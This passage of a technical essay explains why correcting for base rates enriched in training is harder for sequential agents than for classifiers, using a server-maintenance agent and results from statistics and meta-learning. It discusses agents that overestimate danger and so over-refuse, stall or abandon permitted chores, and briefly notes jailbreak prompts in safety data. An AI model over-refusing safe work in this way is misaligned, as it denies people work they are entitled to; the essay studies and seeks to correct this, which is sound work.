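# Why prior correction is harder for sequential agent policies than for classifiers

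## Background: enriched training data and the correction that works for classifiers

Prior correction adjusts a trained model's probabilities for an event that was more or less common in the training data than it is in real use. Statisticians have worked with it since the 1970s, mostly on classifiers, which answer a single question about a single case, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or whether a patient has a disease. For classifiers, the correction often requires only subtracting one number. Developers now also train agents on data with the wrong frequencies. An agent takes a series of actions over a long task, and its early actions help determine which situations it meets later. A wrong frequency can therefore affect an agent in several places, and subtracting one number at the end may not remove the error.

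The base rate, or prior, is how often danger occurs overall, regardless of the evidence in a particular case. Enrichment means making dangerous situations more frequent in training than in use. The deployment distribution is the mix of situations, at their natural frequencies, in which a model is used.

### Why developers oversample rare dangers

If danger turns up in one case in a thousand, a developer who gathers 10,000 cases gets about ten dangerous ones, which is too few to learn much from. Bailer-Jones, Smith and colleagues (2008) faced the same problem in *Finding rare objects and building pure samples*, where they wanted to pick quasars out of a sky survey in which stars outnumber them by thousands to one. They trained their classifier on roughly equal shares of each class and accounted for the true proportions afterwards.

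King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain statistically why this is sensible. Their example is a set of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries since the Second World War, of which 1,042, or 0.34%, were at war. In a logistic regression, each observation adds information in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the probability that it is an event. That product is largest when π is one half and close to zero when π is near zero, so a pair like Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which have hardly any dealings with each other, adds almost no information about war. They calculate that a researcher adding a new variable to such a dataset can save about 99% of the non-fixed cost, with little loss of precision, by keeping every war and only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs. They see little use in collecting more than about two to five times as many non-events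 as events.

Training at the natural rate can also fail outright. Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, often prunes its tree to a single node when all classes but one are rare. The resulting classifier assigns every case to the common class, so it is highly accurate but useless where missing a rare case has serious consequences. King and Zeng describe a milder failure, in which logistic regression on few events underestimates their probability. By their rough approximation for a simplified model, a sample of 1,000 cases with one event gives an intercept about 0.5 too low on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). With ten events, the error shrinks to 0.05.

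The case for enrichment is weaker where data are plentiful. Elkan argued that rebalancing the classes has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners produce. He recommended training on the data as they come and accounting for the seriousness of each kind of error when making decisions. Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, trained trees on 26 data sets, keeping the training set size fixed and varying the rare class's share from 2% to 95%. The natural mix generally did well on error rate, while a balanced mix did well on the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Enrichment therefore seems to improve the ranking of cases by risk, and it matters most when dangerous examples are scarce or expensive.

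Ordinary robot recordings mostly show tasks going well, and having a person steer a robot through hazardous scenes is expensive and can be unsafe. *HazardArena* (2026), a test suite for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, generates the missing examples instead. Given an unsafe instruction, the software produces a run in which the robot begins harmlessly, approaches the relevant area and then returns to a safe resting position. Developers can mix these runs with successful ones and choose the share of training examples that involve danger.

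Safety training for language models relies on similar mixtures. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) used two benign requests for every harmful one, a ratio fixed to compare its settings fairly, not to match real traffic. A smaller share of safety data can also work. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training mix and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Even 5% would be fifty times a natural rate of 0.1%.

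The drawback of enriching the training data is that the model overestimates danger once deployed. This leads to false alarms in a classifier and over-refusal in an agent. Over-refusal means declining, stopping or stalling on a task that is permitted and safe to complete.

### A maintenance agent and the terms that describe it

Suppose a program maintains a company's servers at night by working through a long list of chores, such as reading logs, deleting old files, restarting services and installing updates. Usually none of the chores can do harm, but occasionally one can, as when a folder marked for deletion holds the only copy of a live customer database.

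The state of the job is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent can see part of it, such as the names, sizes and dates of the files. Other parts are hidden, such as whether some program still depends on the folder. The agent can only have a belief about a hidden fact, which is the probability it assigns to that fact given what has happened so far. This belief changes as the job goes on.

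One night's job is an episode. Its trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and outcomes, and its horizon is the number of steps, so a job of 200 commands has a horizon of 200. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent has seen to its next action. Training shapes the policy, which in turn affects what the agent sees. An agent that checks for a backup before every deletion will rarely encounter a half-deleted database, while a hastier one will encounter it fairly often. The state visitation distribution is how often each situation comes up when a particular policy runs in a particular environment. A classifier has no counterpart to this distribution because its verdict on one folder does not affect which folder comes next.

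Value is the total future reward that an agent can expect from a situation, or from an action taken in it. Suppose the developer awards one point for a finished chore, takes away 100 for a destroyed database, and gives zero for a skipped chore. If the choice has no other consequences, deleting the folder has positive value only while the probability of danger is below 1 in 101. An agent that estimates the risk at 20% when it is really 0.5% will therefore skip a chore that is worth doing.

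### From Bayes' rule to a single number

Strip the agent down to one judgement about one folder and what remains is a classification problem. Write *x* for the evidence (names, sizes, dates) and *y* for the class, with *y* = 1 if deleting the folder is dangerous and *y* = 0 if it is safe. Let π be the base rate of danger. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, reads

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid y=1)}{p(x\mid y=0)}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

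The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio: how much more often this evidence occurs among dangerous folders than among safe ones. The second is the prior odds. Enrichment changes the second factor and, if the developer does it properly, leaves the first alone. Write the equation once with the training base rate and once with the deployment base rate, divide one by the other, and the likelihood ratio cancels:

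$$\text{corrected odds}=\text{model odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

The correction uses only the model's output and the two base rates, so it can be made without knowing the likelihood ratio or anything else about how the model reached its answer.

Epidemiologists usually credit this result to Prentice and Pyke (1979), according to King and Zeng, and econometricians credit it to Manski and Lerman (1977), who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. Elkan proved the two-class version as a theorem about true probabilities, which holds regardless of how a classifier produces its estimates. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived it for any number of classes and already described the formula as well known. Their version multiplies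 each class's probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one.

For example, if dangerous cases make up 50% of the training data and 1% of real cases, the prior odds of danger are 1 in training and 1/99 in deployment. The correction therefore divides the model's odds by 99, which on the log-odds scale means subtracting ln 99, or about 4.6.

| Model's score | Model's odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
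|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 10.1 | 0.91 |

Counting cases shows why the score falls from 0.90 to 0.083. Suppose a pattern in the file names occurs in 9% of dangerous folders and 1% of safe ones. A balanced training set of 10,000 folders has 5,000 of each kind, so the pattern appears in 450 dangerous folders and 50 safe ones, and the correct score is 450/500, or 0.90. Among 10,000 real folders, only 100 are dangerous. The pattern appears in 9 of those and in 99 of the 9,900 safe ones, so the correct score is 9/108, or 0.083. The pattern is as common within each kind of folder as it was in training, but a much larger share of the folders are safe.

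In a logistic regression, only the intercept needs correcting. The model's log-odds are an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features, and King and Zeng show that sampling by outcome shifts the intercept by the log of the ratio in the formula but leaves the estimated weights valid. Developers can make the same kind of correction to the outputs of a neural network classifier. Before the network converts its raw scores (logits) into probabilities, they can subtract the log of each class's training prior and add the log of its deployment prior. Such a correction is a fixed offset, meaning that one constant, or one constant per class or action, is added to the model's outputs in every situation.

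The two-class correction subtracts the same amount from every log-odds, so it doesn't change the order of the cases. Measures that depend only on ranking, such as the area under the ROC curve, don't change either. Enrichment and prior correction therefore work well together for classifiers, because enrichment improves the ordering and the correction fixes the scale without changing that ordering. Bailer-Jones and colleagues used both on simulated spectra, with quasars making up one in every 2,000 objects. At one brightness level, they could collect 65% of the quasars while keeping contamination of the sample below 1 in 40,000.

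The correction does change decisions, because a decision compares a probability with a threshold. In a small example from the same paper, a classifier trained on equal numbers of stars and quasars gives an object a 0.8 chance of being a quasar. If stars are in fact nine times as common, the corrected probability is 0.31, and the better guess is a star. A developer can get the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and moving the threshold. In the 50%-to-1% example, acting when the corrected probability passes 0.5 is the same as acting when the raw score passes 0.99.

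The threshold should also reflect costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, Elkan's rule for two classes is to raise the alarm when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a miss. In this example, an uncorrected model with a threshold of 0.5 therefore acts exactly like a corrected one whose threshold was set by treating a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Weiss and Provost remark that some practitioners leave the bias in for this reason. But a developer who leaves it in and also sets the threshold by cost accounts for the costs twice. Suppose the developer considers a lost database 100 times as bad as a skipped chore, and so sets the threshold at 1 in 101. Applied to uncorrected scores, that threshold will stop the agent at real risks as low as about 1 in 10,000.

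### What the formula needs

The developer has to know the base rates in both training and deployment. The training rate can be counted from the data, but the deployment rate can be hard to estimate for the rare dangers that call for enrichment. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 real cases contain only one danger on average. An error in the deployment rate shifts every corrected log-odds by the same amount. If the developer assumes 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, a raw score of 0.99 is corrected to 0.50 when it should be 0.09.

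Saerens and colleagues estimate the deployment rate from unlabelled real cases. Their method starts with the training base rate as its estimate, corrects every output using that estimate, and takes the average of the corrected outputs as the next estimate, repeating until the estimate stops changing. This is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, and each round raises the likelihood of the new data. They tested it with a small neural network trained on 500 artificial cases of each of two classes. On test sets where the first class made up 10% of cases, the method estimated 14.7%. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, which is most of the available gain, since supplying the true rate gave 94.0%. The experiment did not test rates below 10%. An overestimate of 4.7 percentage points does little harm at a true rate of 10%, but at a true rate of 1% the same error would multiply the prior odds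 by about six.

Each class must also look the same in training as in use. Dangerous folders in the training set must resemble dangerous folders in the world, and safe folders must resemble safe ones, so that only the proportions differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) calls this prior shift and distinguishes it from conditional shift, in which the appearance of the classes changes. The formula covers only prior shift.

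King and Zeng give a classic example of how a researcher can break this condition without noticing. The researcher collects all the liver-cancer patients at the local hospital and compares them with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. The patients differ from the sample not only in having cancer but also in having sought care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests, and a model fitted to these data mixes the effects of all these differences. Safety data can have the same problem. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* drew its harmful requests from a pool of jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards, and its benign requests from a separate collection of plain queries. A model trained on such a mixture may partly learn what jailbreak prompts look like, and changing the base rate cannot undo that. King and Zeng add that prior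 correction assumes independent random sampling within each class, and that sampling in several stages calls for other methods. Successive steps of one maintenance job violate that independence assumption.

The last requirement is that the model's outputs are close to the true probabilities for the data it trained on. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) observe in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that the original EM paper stated this condition but later work rarely mentions it, although every method that adjusts a model's outputs depends on it. They also note that most current classifiers, including deep networks, are poorly calibrated and often overconfident.

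A poorly fitted model's outputs may reflect a base rate different from the one in its training data. Bailer-Jones and colleagues warned that a neural network trained on 1,000 stars and one quasar doesn't in general behave as if the prior odds were 1,000 to 1. To find the model's actual prior, one averages its outputs over a test set with the training proportions. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) measured the gap on a set of photographs in 100 classes, the most common of which had 200 times as many training examples as the rarest. Their network favoured the common classes even more strongly than the class counts implied. On a balanced test, correcting with the class counts raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 48.7%, and correcting instead with the prior measured from the model's own outputs raised it slightly further, to 49.6%.

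The correction is worthwhile where its conditions roughly hold. Weiss and Provost found that correcting trees trained on balanced data lowered the error rate by a relative 10.6% across 26 data sets and raised it on only one. King and Zeng consider weighting the training examples somewhat more robust when a developer suspects that the form of the model is wrong. Weighting restores the natural frequencies during training, so the outputs need no correction afterwards.

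### Two tests from 2026

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested how different ways of rebalancing training data affect a model's probabilities. The study used five public data sets, with between 1.9 and 70 common cases for every rare one, and two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and gradient boosting, with ten random seeds for each combination. Liu made the classes equal in size by discarding common cases, by duplicating rare ones, or by SMOTE, which creates new rare cases at points between neighbouring real ones. Liu then measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated probability, takes the gap in each group between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

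Without resampling, the mean error was 0.052. SMOTE raised it to 0.061 and duplication to 0.064. Discarding cases raised it to 0.186, partly because this left only about 50 training examples in the most imbalanced data set. Liu then applied the prior-correction formula to the gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE. Their mean error did not change significantly (from 0.090 to 0.096), but on the data set "adult" it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, which uses held-out labelled cases to fit a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies, reduced the mean error to 0.026. It also slightly worsened the ranking, lowering the area under the curve from 0.863 to 0.835.

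Liu's explanation is that SMOTE alters the rare class itself. Points halfway between real dangers are not quite real dangers, so the likelihood ratio no longer cancels. That would violate the requirement that each class keep its appearance, and it is a natural worry for anyone who fills a training set with generated hazards. But Liu calls this a hypothesis, and the results are also consistent with another explanation. Gradient boosting had an error of 0.082 without resampling and 0.089 with SMOTE, so most of the error the formula was supposed to correct did not come from base rates. Duplicating rare cases, which does not alter their appearance, raised the error about as little as SMOTE did, even though both methods moved the training share to 50%. Perhaps the models' predictions never fully reflected the 50% prior. Subtracting the full correction would then overshoot, which would fit the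 result on "adult". Applying the formula to the duplicated data would help separate the two explanations, but Liu reports it only for SMOTE.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested correction under conditions that favour it. Typed decision models take an input and a list of options and return a probability for each option, without writing any text. The study focused on Jev, a commercial model of this type. The researchers used five public data sets with human labels, two covering requests to digital assistants and the others covering financial sentiment, hate speech and types of question. They resampled the test cases to 50 class mixes, which changed only how often each class occurred and not what its cases looked like. They fixed their 35 statistical tests before the final runs.

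Jev has no training base rate for these tasks, so the researchers used its average prediction on a development set as a stand-in and ran the EM procedure from there, without labels. Calibration error fell by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 on hate speech. On the other three data sets, the effect was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The mean error on hate speech fell only from 0.271 to 0.254, so the probabilities were still poor. It fell to 0.071 when the researchers first used labelled development data to rescale the outputs and learn one constant per class, and then ran EM.

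Most of Jev's error on hate speech was present before the class frequencies changed, since its error on the original test set was 0.279. A correction for base rates therefore had little to correct. In an exploratory analysis from the same study, the researchers started EM from the true class shares instead of the model's average prediction. For every model without task training, this left calibration error higher on both of these data sets than applying no correction. That agrees with Bhat and colleagues that the prior to divide out is the one the model actually has.

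Both studies used labelled data to do what the formula alone could not. This remedy is awkward for rare dangers because labelled samples of similar size would contain very few of them. The development sets for financial sentiment and hate speech held 775 and 1,921 labelled examples. At a natural rate of 0.1%, samples of those sizes would contain about one and two dangerous cases, respectively.

### The maintenance agent's two hazard rates

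For an agent, it is natural to state the base rate per step, as a hazard rate, the probability that danger arises at a given step. Suppose the maintenance agent's hazard rate is 0.1% in real use, or about one danger in 1,000 steps, and its developer trains it at 5%, or about one in 20.

The prior odds are then 1 to 999 in use and 1 to 19 in training. For a classifier that judged each step independently, the correction would divide the odds by 52.6, which subtracts 3.96 from the log-odds and lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.15. But the maintenance agent's judgment at each step depends on its trajectory so far, and a danger that arose at step 40 may still be there at step 41.

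## Danger estimates that change during an episode

An agent with memory can carry its estimate of danger from one step to the next and revise it as observations come in. If the danger is either present or absent from the start, the training base rate enters the estimate once, and one constant removes its effect. If danger can arise at any step, the base rate enters at every step, and the size of the error depends on what the agent has observed.

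### Danger that is fixed but hidden

Suppose a folder either holds the live database or does not, and nothing that happens during the night changes this. The agent collects clues, such as a log entry, a file date or a list of open connections. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn. On the log-odds scale the multiplications become additions:

$$\log\frac{b_t}{1-b_t}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log \ell_i$$

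Here *b<sub>t</sub>* is the belief in danger after *t* observations, π is the base rate, and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the likelihood ratio of observation *i*, given the observations before it. The base rate appears in only one term, which never changes. A belief that uses the training base rate therefore differs from the correct one by the same amount after any number of observations.

When 50% of training cases and 1% of real cases are dangerous, the constant is 4.6, the same as for the classifier. The table shows its effect when each clue is three times as common in dangerous folders as in safe ones.

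| Clues seen | Belief at the training rate | Corrected belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.21 |

The agent's actions don't themselves change the sum. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent chooses its actions without knowing the hidden fact, so the choice is not evidence about that fact. Only what the agent observes afterwards is evidence.

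A corrected belief is useful because the best decision rule can take it as input. A problem in which the agent sees only part of the state is called a partially observable Markov decision process. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) explains that the belief in such a problem is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything in the history that matters for the decision. The prior determines the initial belief, and after that the rule needs only the current belief.

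*Exact boundaries in sequential testing for phase-type distributions* (2013) describes a simple case in which an observer must decide between two hypotheses. Each observation adds a fixed loss, and each kind of wrong decision carries a penalty. The best rule is to stop once the observer's belief leaves a certain interval, which is the same for every prior. If the observer tracks the accumulated evidence instead of the belief, changing the prior shifts both ends of the interval by the same constant.

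Suppose the loss function makes it best for the maintenance agent to delete a folder once its estimated probability of danger falls below 0.2%, and to give up on the folder once that probability passes 80%. At a base rate of 1%, the agent needs evidence of about 5 to 1 in favour of safety before it deletes, and 396 to 1 in favour of danger before it gives up. At a base rate of 50%, it needs 499 to 1 and 4 to 1. An uncorrected agent that still assumes the 50% rate would keep checking harmless folders long after it had enough evidence to delete them, and would abandon others on weak evidence of danger. Subtracting 4.6 from its log-odds corrects both errors without changing the thresholds.

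### Danger that can arise at any step

Now suppose the folder is safe when the job starts, but at any step another program may begin storing live data in it, and the danger then stays. Statisticians call the task of noticing such a moment quickest change detection, and it grew out of quality control in factories. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, present the Bayesian version, which Shiryaev worked out in the 1960s. Let *O<sub>t</sub>* be the odds that danger has arisen by step *t*, starting from zero, and let *h* be the hazard rate. Then

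$$O_{t+1}=\frac{O_t+h}{1-h}\times \ell_{t+1}$$

The fraction accounts for the passage of time. Before the next observation arrives, a share *h* of the remaining probability of safety moves to danger, which raises the numerator of the odds and lowers the denominator. The result is then multiplied by the observation's likelihood ratio, as before. (Two of the chapter's versions of the formula misprint the added *h* as a 1.) Halme and Koivunen's 2026 review, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, still uses this as the standard update.

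The maintenance agent trained at a hazard rate of 5% and is deployed where the rate is 0.1%. The table gives its odds of danger after 50 steps under four histories. An uninformative observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reassuring one has a ratio of 0.5.

| The 50 observations | Odds at *h* = 0.05 | Odds at *h* = 0.001 | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uninformative | 12.0 | 0.051 | 234 times |
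| All reassuring | 0.056 | 0.0010 | 55 times |
| 25 reassuring, then 25 uninformative | 2.8 | 0.026 | 106 times |
| 25 uninformative, then 25 reassuring | 0.056 | 0.0010 | 55 times |

In the first history, an agent that has seen nothing suspicious believes that danger is 92% likely, when the right figure is 4.9%.

No constant correction fits all four rows. The classifier's correction, dividing the odds by 52.6, is nearly right for the second history, but in the first it leaves a belief of 19% where 4.9% is correct. A correction that varied with the step number would do no better, because all four rows are at step 50. If it were tuned to the first row, dividing the odds by 234, the agent would underestimate the danger in the second row by a factor of four, which is an error in the unsafe direction. The last two rows contain the same observations in a different order but need different corrections,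 so the step number and the total evidence don't determine the correction.

The inflation varies because it depends on when the danger might have started. The training rate inflates the odds by a factor of 52.6 for a danger that arose at the latest step, and by a factor of 618 for one that arose 50 steps ago, because the higher rate also makes it less likely that the folder stayed safe through all the steps since. The overall inflation is an average over the possible starting times, weighted by how plausible each one is. Reassuring evidence lowers this average by making early starts less plausible, since a danger that had been present all along would probably have left traces, while uninformative evidence leaves early starts as plausible as before.

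Veeravalli and Banerjee's formula for the log-odds separates the parts:

$$\log O_t=\log h+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log \ell_i+t\,|\log(1-h)|+\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\log\!\left(1+\frac{h}{O_k}\right)$$

The first term is constant and the third depends only on the step number. Together they make the trained agent's log-odds 6.43 too high at step 50. The last term depends on every earlier belief, and it reduces that error by 0.97 in the all-uninformative history and by 2.41 in the all-reassuring one. Its contributions are largest when the odds are small compared with *h*, which is when the agent has the most reason to think there is no danger.

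The same difficulty arises when dangers can pass as well as appear. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the best update for an observer whose data source may switch back and forth between two alternatives. At each step, the observer must recompute a prior term from its previous belief and the hazard rate, then add the latest evidence to get the new log-odds.

How much harm a wrong hazard rate does depends on how informative the observations are. Veeravalli and Banerjee compare the average evidence from each observation once danger is present with |log(1 − *h*)|, the amount that the passage of time adds to the log-odds at each step. In their opening example, the change shifts the data by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so each observation adds just 0.005 on average. Time adds 0.051 per step at the training rate and 0.001 at the real one. With signals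 that faint, an agent trained at 5% would learn mostly to count steps, while in real use it should rely mostly on what it observes.

A wrong hazard rate also makes the decision rule unreliable. Halme and Koivunen show that an observer who raises the alarm when the belief that danger has arisen reaches 1 − α will raise a false one with probability at most α, but this guarantee assumes the right hazard rate. With a threshold of 90% and uninformative observations, an agent that uses the training rate will raise the alarm at step 45. In real use the chance that danger has arisen by then is 4.4%, so about 96% of these alarms would be false, instead of at most 10%.

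Correcting the belief but keeping the old rule can be even worse, because the best threshold now depends on the hazard rate too. Take Veeravalli and Banerjee's cost function, with a penalty of 1 point for each step of undetected danger and 10 for a false alarm, and again suppose that the observations carry no information. Waiting one more step adds an expected penalty equal to the probability that danger is already present. It also reduces the expected false-alarm penalty by 10 points times the probability that danger arises at that step, since the alarm would then be a true one. The agent should therefore stop once the odds of danger reach 10*h*. This threshold is 0.5 at the training rate, reached at step 8, and 0.01 at the real rate, reached at step 10. An agent that combined the corrected belief with the trained threshold of 0.5 would wait until step 406, past the end of a 200-step job.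 With neither corrected, it would stop at step 8, only two steps before the best time. The two errors nearly cancel in this example and might not in others, but the example shows that a belief and a rule trained together may need to be corrected together.

### How training builds the rate into an agent's memory

If an agent reported its belief at every step, a developer could correct those beliefs exactly, even when danger can arise at any time. The developer would calculate each observation's likelihood ratio from two successive reports and the training hazard rate, then recompute the beliefs in order using the real rate. This correction requires the full history of beliefs.

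Most agents do not report such a belief. Computing it exactly takes too much computation in practice, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so deep reinforcement learning trains a network to encode the history as a learned vector and choose an action from it. Theory and experiment both suggest that this vector is related to Bayesian belief, at least in problems small enough to check. If the two were largely unrelated, the arithmetic above might not describe real agents.

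Ortega and colleagues explain why a network trained this way learns to match Bayesian beliefs. In each training episode, the developer's simulator draws a hidden fact at random, and the network has to predict or act well from the trajectory alone. Among training episodes that begin with the same 50 observations, the share in which danger has arisen by then is, by definition, the Bayesian probability of danger given those observations, with the training rate as the prior. A network that minimises its average error over those episodes ends up matching that share, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. In the enriched training set, danger has arisen by step 50 in 92% of the episodes that begin with 50 uninformative observations, so training rewards the network for behaving as if danger were 92% likely.

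The simplest example is a network of 20 memory cells that learned to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the exact probability that the next toss is heads, after *n* heads in *t* tosses, is (*n* + 1)/(*t* + 2). The added 1 and 2 come from the prior and are present in every prediction. The trained network's memory states formed a grid that closely resembled the exact solution, in which each state corresponds to a count of heads and tails.

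Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were choices between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents. The researchers also trained a second network to translate between the memory states of the two kinds of agent. They could reconstruct the optimal agent's state and outputs well from a trained network's memory. The reverse translation was less reliable, probably because the trained networks kept details that a Bayesian would discard, such as the order of the tosses. The evidence from memory states is weaker than the behavioural evidence, since on the slot machines even untrained networks often had states that translated well.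 The episodes were only 20 steps long.

A later experiment is closer to the case of arising danger. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers and several recurrent networks on sequences of 256 zeros and ones, in which the frequency of ones changed abruptly at unmarked points. The changes followed four rules, two of which have an efficient exact Bayesian algorithm. On one of these two, every network matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly, whatever its random starting point. On the other, the best runs came close, with a slightly larger error for the simplest recurrent network. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and predicted each change. By analogy, if a developer always inserts the hazard at the same point in the episode, the agent would probably learn that too.

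Genewein and colleagues then tested the networks on sequences whose changes followed a rule absent from training. Networks trained on the first exact rule did about as badly as the exact algorithm for that rule, which now had the wrong prior. Networks trained on the second rule did slightly better than the algorithm for that rule, but the more closely a network had fitted its training rule, the less robust it seemed to be. Better training did not protect against a wrong prior and may have entrenched it. The experiments used only binary sequences, and the researchers say that extending the results to richer data is speculative.

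More recent results with transformers are consistent with this. In *Universal priors* (2026), a pretrained transformer came very close to the Bayesian estimator for its training prior. When inputs differed in length from those in training, its outputs matched a modified posterior that gives the evidence more or less than its full weight. An agent whose real jobs run longer than its training episodes would then have a second error in addition to the wrong base rate, and prior correction would not remove it.

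*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) splits a transformer's excess error into the network's distance from the Bayesian prediction under its training prior and that prediction's distance from the best possible one. Only the first part depends on how much the test distribution differs from the training prior, and a larger network with more training data can make it as small as desired. This is encouraging, but the analysis assumes that all the examples in an episode come from one unchanging source. This assumption fits a fixed hidden fact, where the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. When danger can arise at any step, the hazard rate affects the belief again at every step, and no amount of past evidence can settle whether something has just gone wrong.

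### Action preferences in place of beliefs

When a trained agent behaves as though it held a belief, that belief is hard to correct at the output because the agent outputs preferences among actions. Ortega and colleagues' reward-seeking agent, for example, outputs an estimated value for each action and keeps its summary of the past in a separate memory vector. Mikulik and colleagues' slot-machine agents output a score for each action, which a standard formula converts into probabilities.

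An agent's preference between actions depends on both its belief in danger and the stakes. If a finished chore earns one point and a destroyed database loses 100, deleting a folder is worth 1 − 101*b* points more than skipping it, where *b* is the probability the agent assigns to danger. Enrichment lowers this difference by 88 points after 50 uninformative steps and by 5 after 50 reassuring ones. The shift varies even when the danger is fixed from the start. In the example with the clues, the log-odds of danger were always 4.6 too high, but the difference is 49 points too low before the first clue and 73 too low after it.

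The developer also cannot infer the belief from the preferences. An agent trained to maximise reward learns to delete whenever its belief is below 1 in 101, so beliefs of 0.5% and 0.01% produce the same action with nearly the same confidence. Mikulik and colleagues faced a related problem. Because several policies can be optimal for the same task, they had to compare their agents' rewards instead of their action probabilities.

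The agent's memory may still contain the belief, but Mikulik and colleagues could find it only because they already had the exact solution and could map the agent's memory onto it. Developers of agents for real work have no such reference. A design that represents the belief explicitly might give them something to inspect. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) modifies a recurrent network called RWKV, replacing its "opaque hidden state" with an explicit estimate and its uncertainty, which the policy uses to choose actions. But the network learns both quantities from the training data, so they would presumably reflect the training hazard rate, and neither is labelled as the probability of a particular danger.

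### When a shifted frequency changes the best policy

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that a wrong frequency in training matters only in some cases, and works out which ones. The paper studies curricula, which are training schemes that keep choosing the environments an agent can learn most from and so change how often each kind appears. It calls the resulting mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift, but the argument applies to any enriched training set.

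Let θ stand for the facts about the environment that vary from episode to episode, such as which folders are live. Given a trajectory τ, the value of following a policy μ from then on is proportional to

$$\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)\,V(\mu\mid\tau,\theta)$$

The frequencies appear only in *P*(θ), which weights each possible set of facts. If several sets are compatible with the trajectory, changing the weights can change which policy ranks best. If the trajectory determines the facts, every term but one is zero. The sum is then the value given the true facts times a constant shared by all policies, so changing the weights doesn't affect the ranking.

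The researchers illustrate the condition with a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy. A curriculum would show the car a lot of ice, since that is where it has most to learn. If the car could see ice from a distance, this would do no harm, because the best policy would be to slow down for ice and drive normally elsewhere, however common ice was. But ice is usually hard to spot in advance, so the car must choose its speed without knowing whether the road ahead is icy. If it has learned that ice is common, it will drive too slowly in fair weather.

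Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the best policy to change. The maintenance agent's choice changes only if enrichment moves its estimated probability of danger across the threshold of 1 in 101. If the estimate rises from 60% to 90%, the agent should leave the folder alone at both estimates.

The condition applies to each trajectory separately, so it can hold at one point in an episode and fail at another. The car's speed when it reached the ice depended on how common ice is, but once the car is sliding, the ice is no longer in doubt and the best response does not depend on how common it is. Jiang and colleagues add that a fact can remain uncertain because finding out takes a lot of time or effort. The maintenance agent could check whether any program on the network uses a folder, and the results would make the base rate irrelevant to the deletion. But whether the check is worth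 the time depends on how likely the danger was beforehand, so the training rate still matters for that decision.

The argument also holds only if training and deployment cover the same cases, though the proportions may differ. If a kind of danger never occurs in training, the agent may handle it badly even when the danger is in plain view. An agent can also observe the present clearly without knowing what will happen next. An agent driving on a visibly dry stretch of road still can't tell whether the road is dry around the next bend, and an agent that has just confirmed that a folder is unused can't be sure it will stay unused until the deletion finishes.

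## Which situations the agent reaches and learns from

Enrichment also changes which situations an agent encounters in training. An agent that seldom reached the end of a task in training may handle the end badly, even if it judges danger correctly. Once the agent is deployed, its own caution affects how much danger it can encounter.

### Three ways to enrich an agent's training

How often an agent reaches each situation depends on where its jobs start, on its policy and on how the environment responds. Write $d_t(s)$ for the probability that the agent is in situation *s* at step *t*, $\mu(a\mid s)$ for the probability that its policy then chooses action *a*, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that this action leads to situation *s′*. Then

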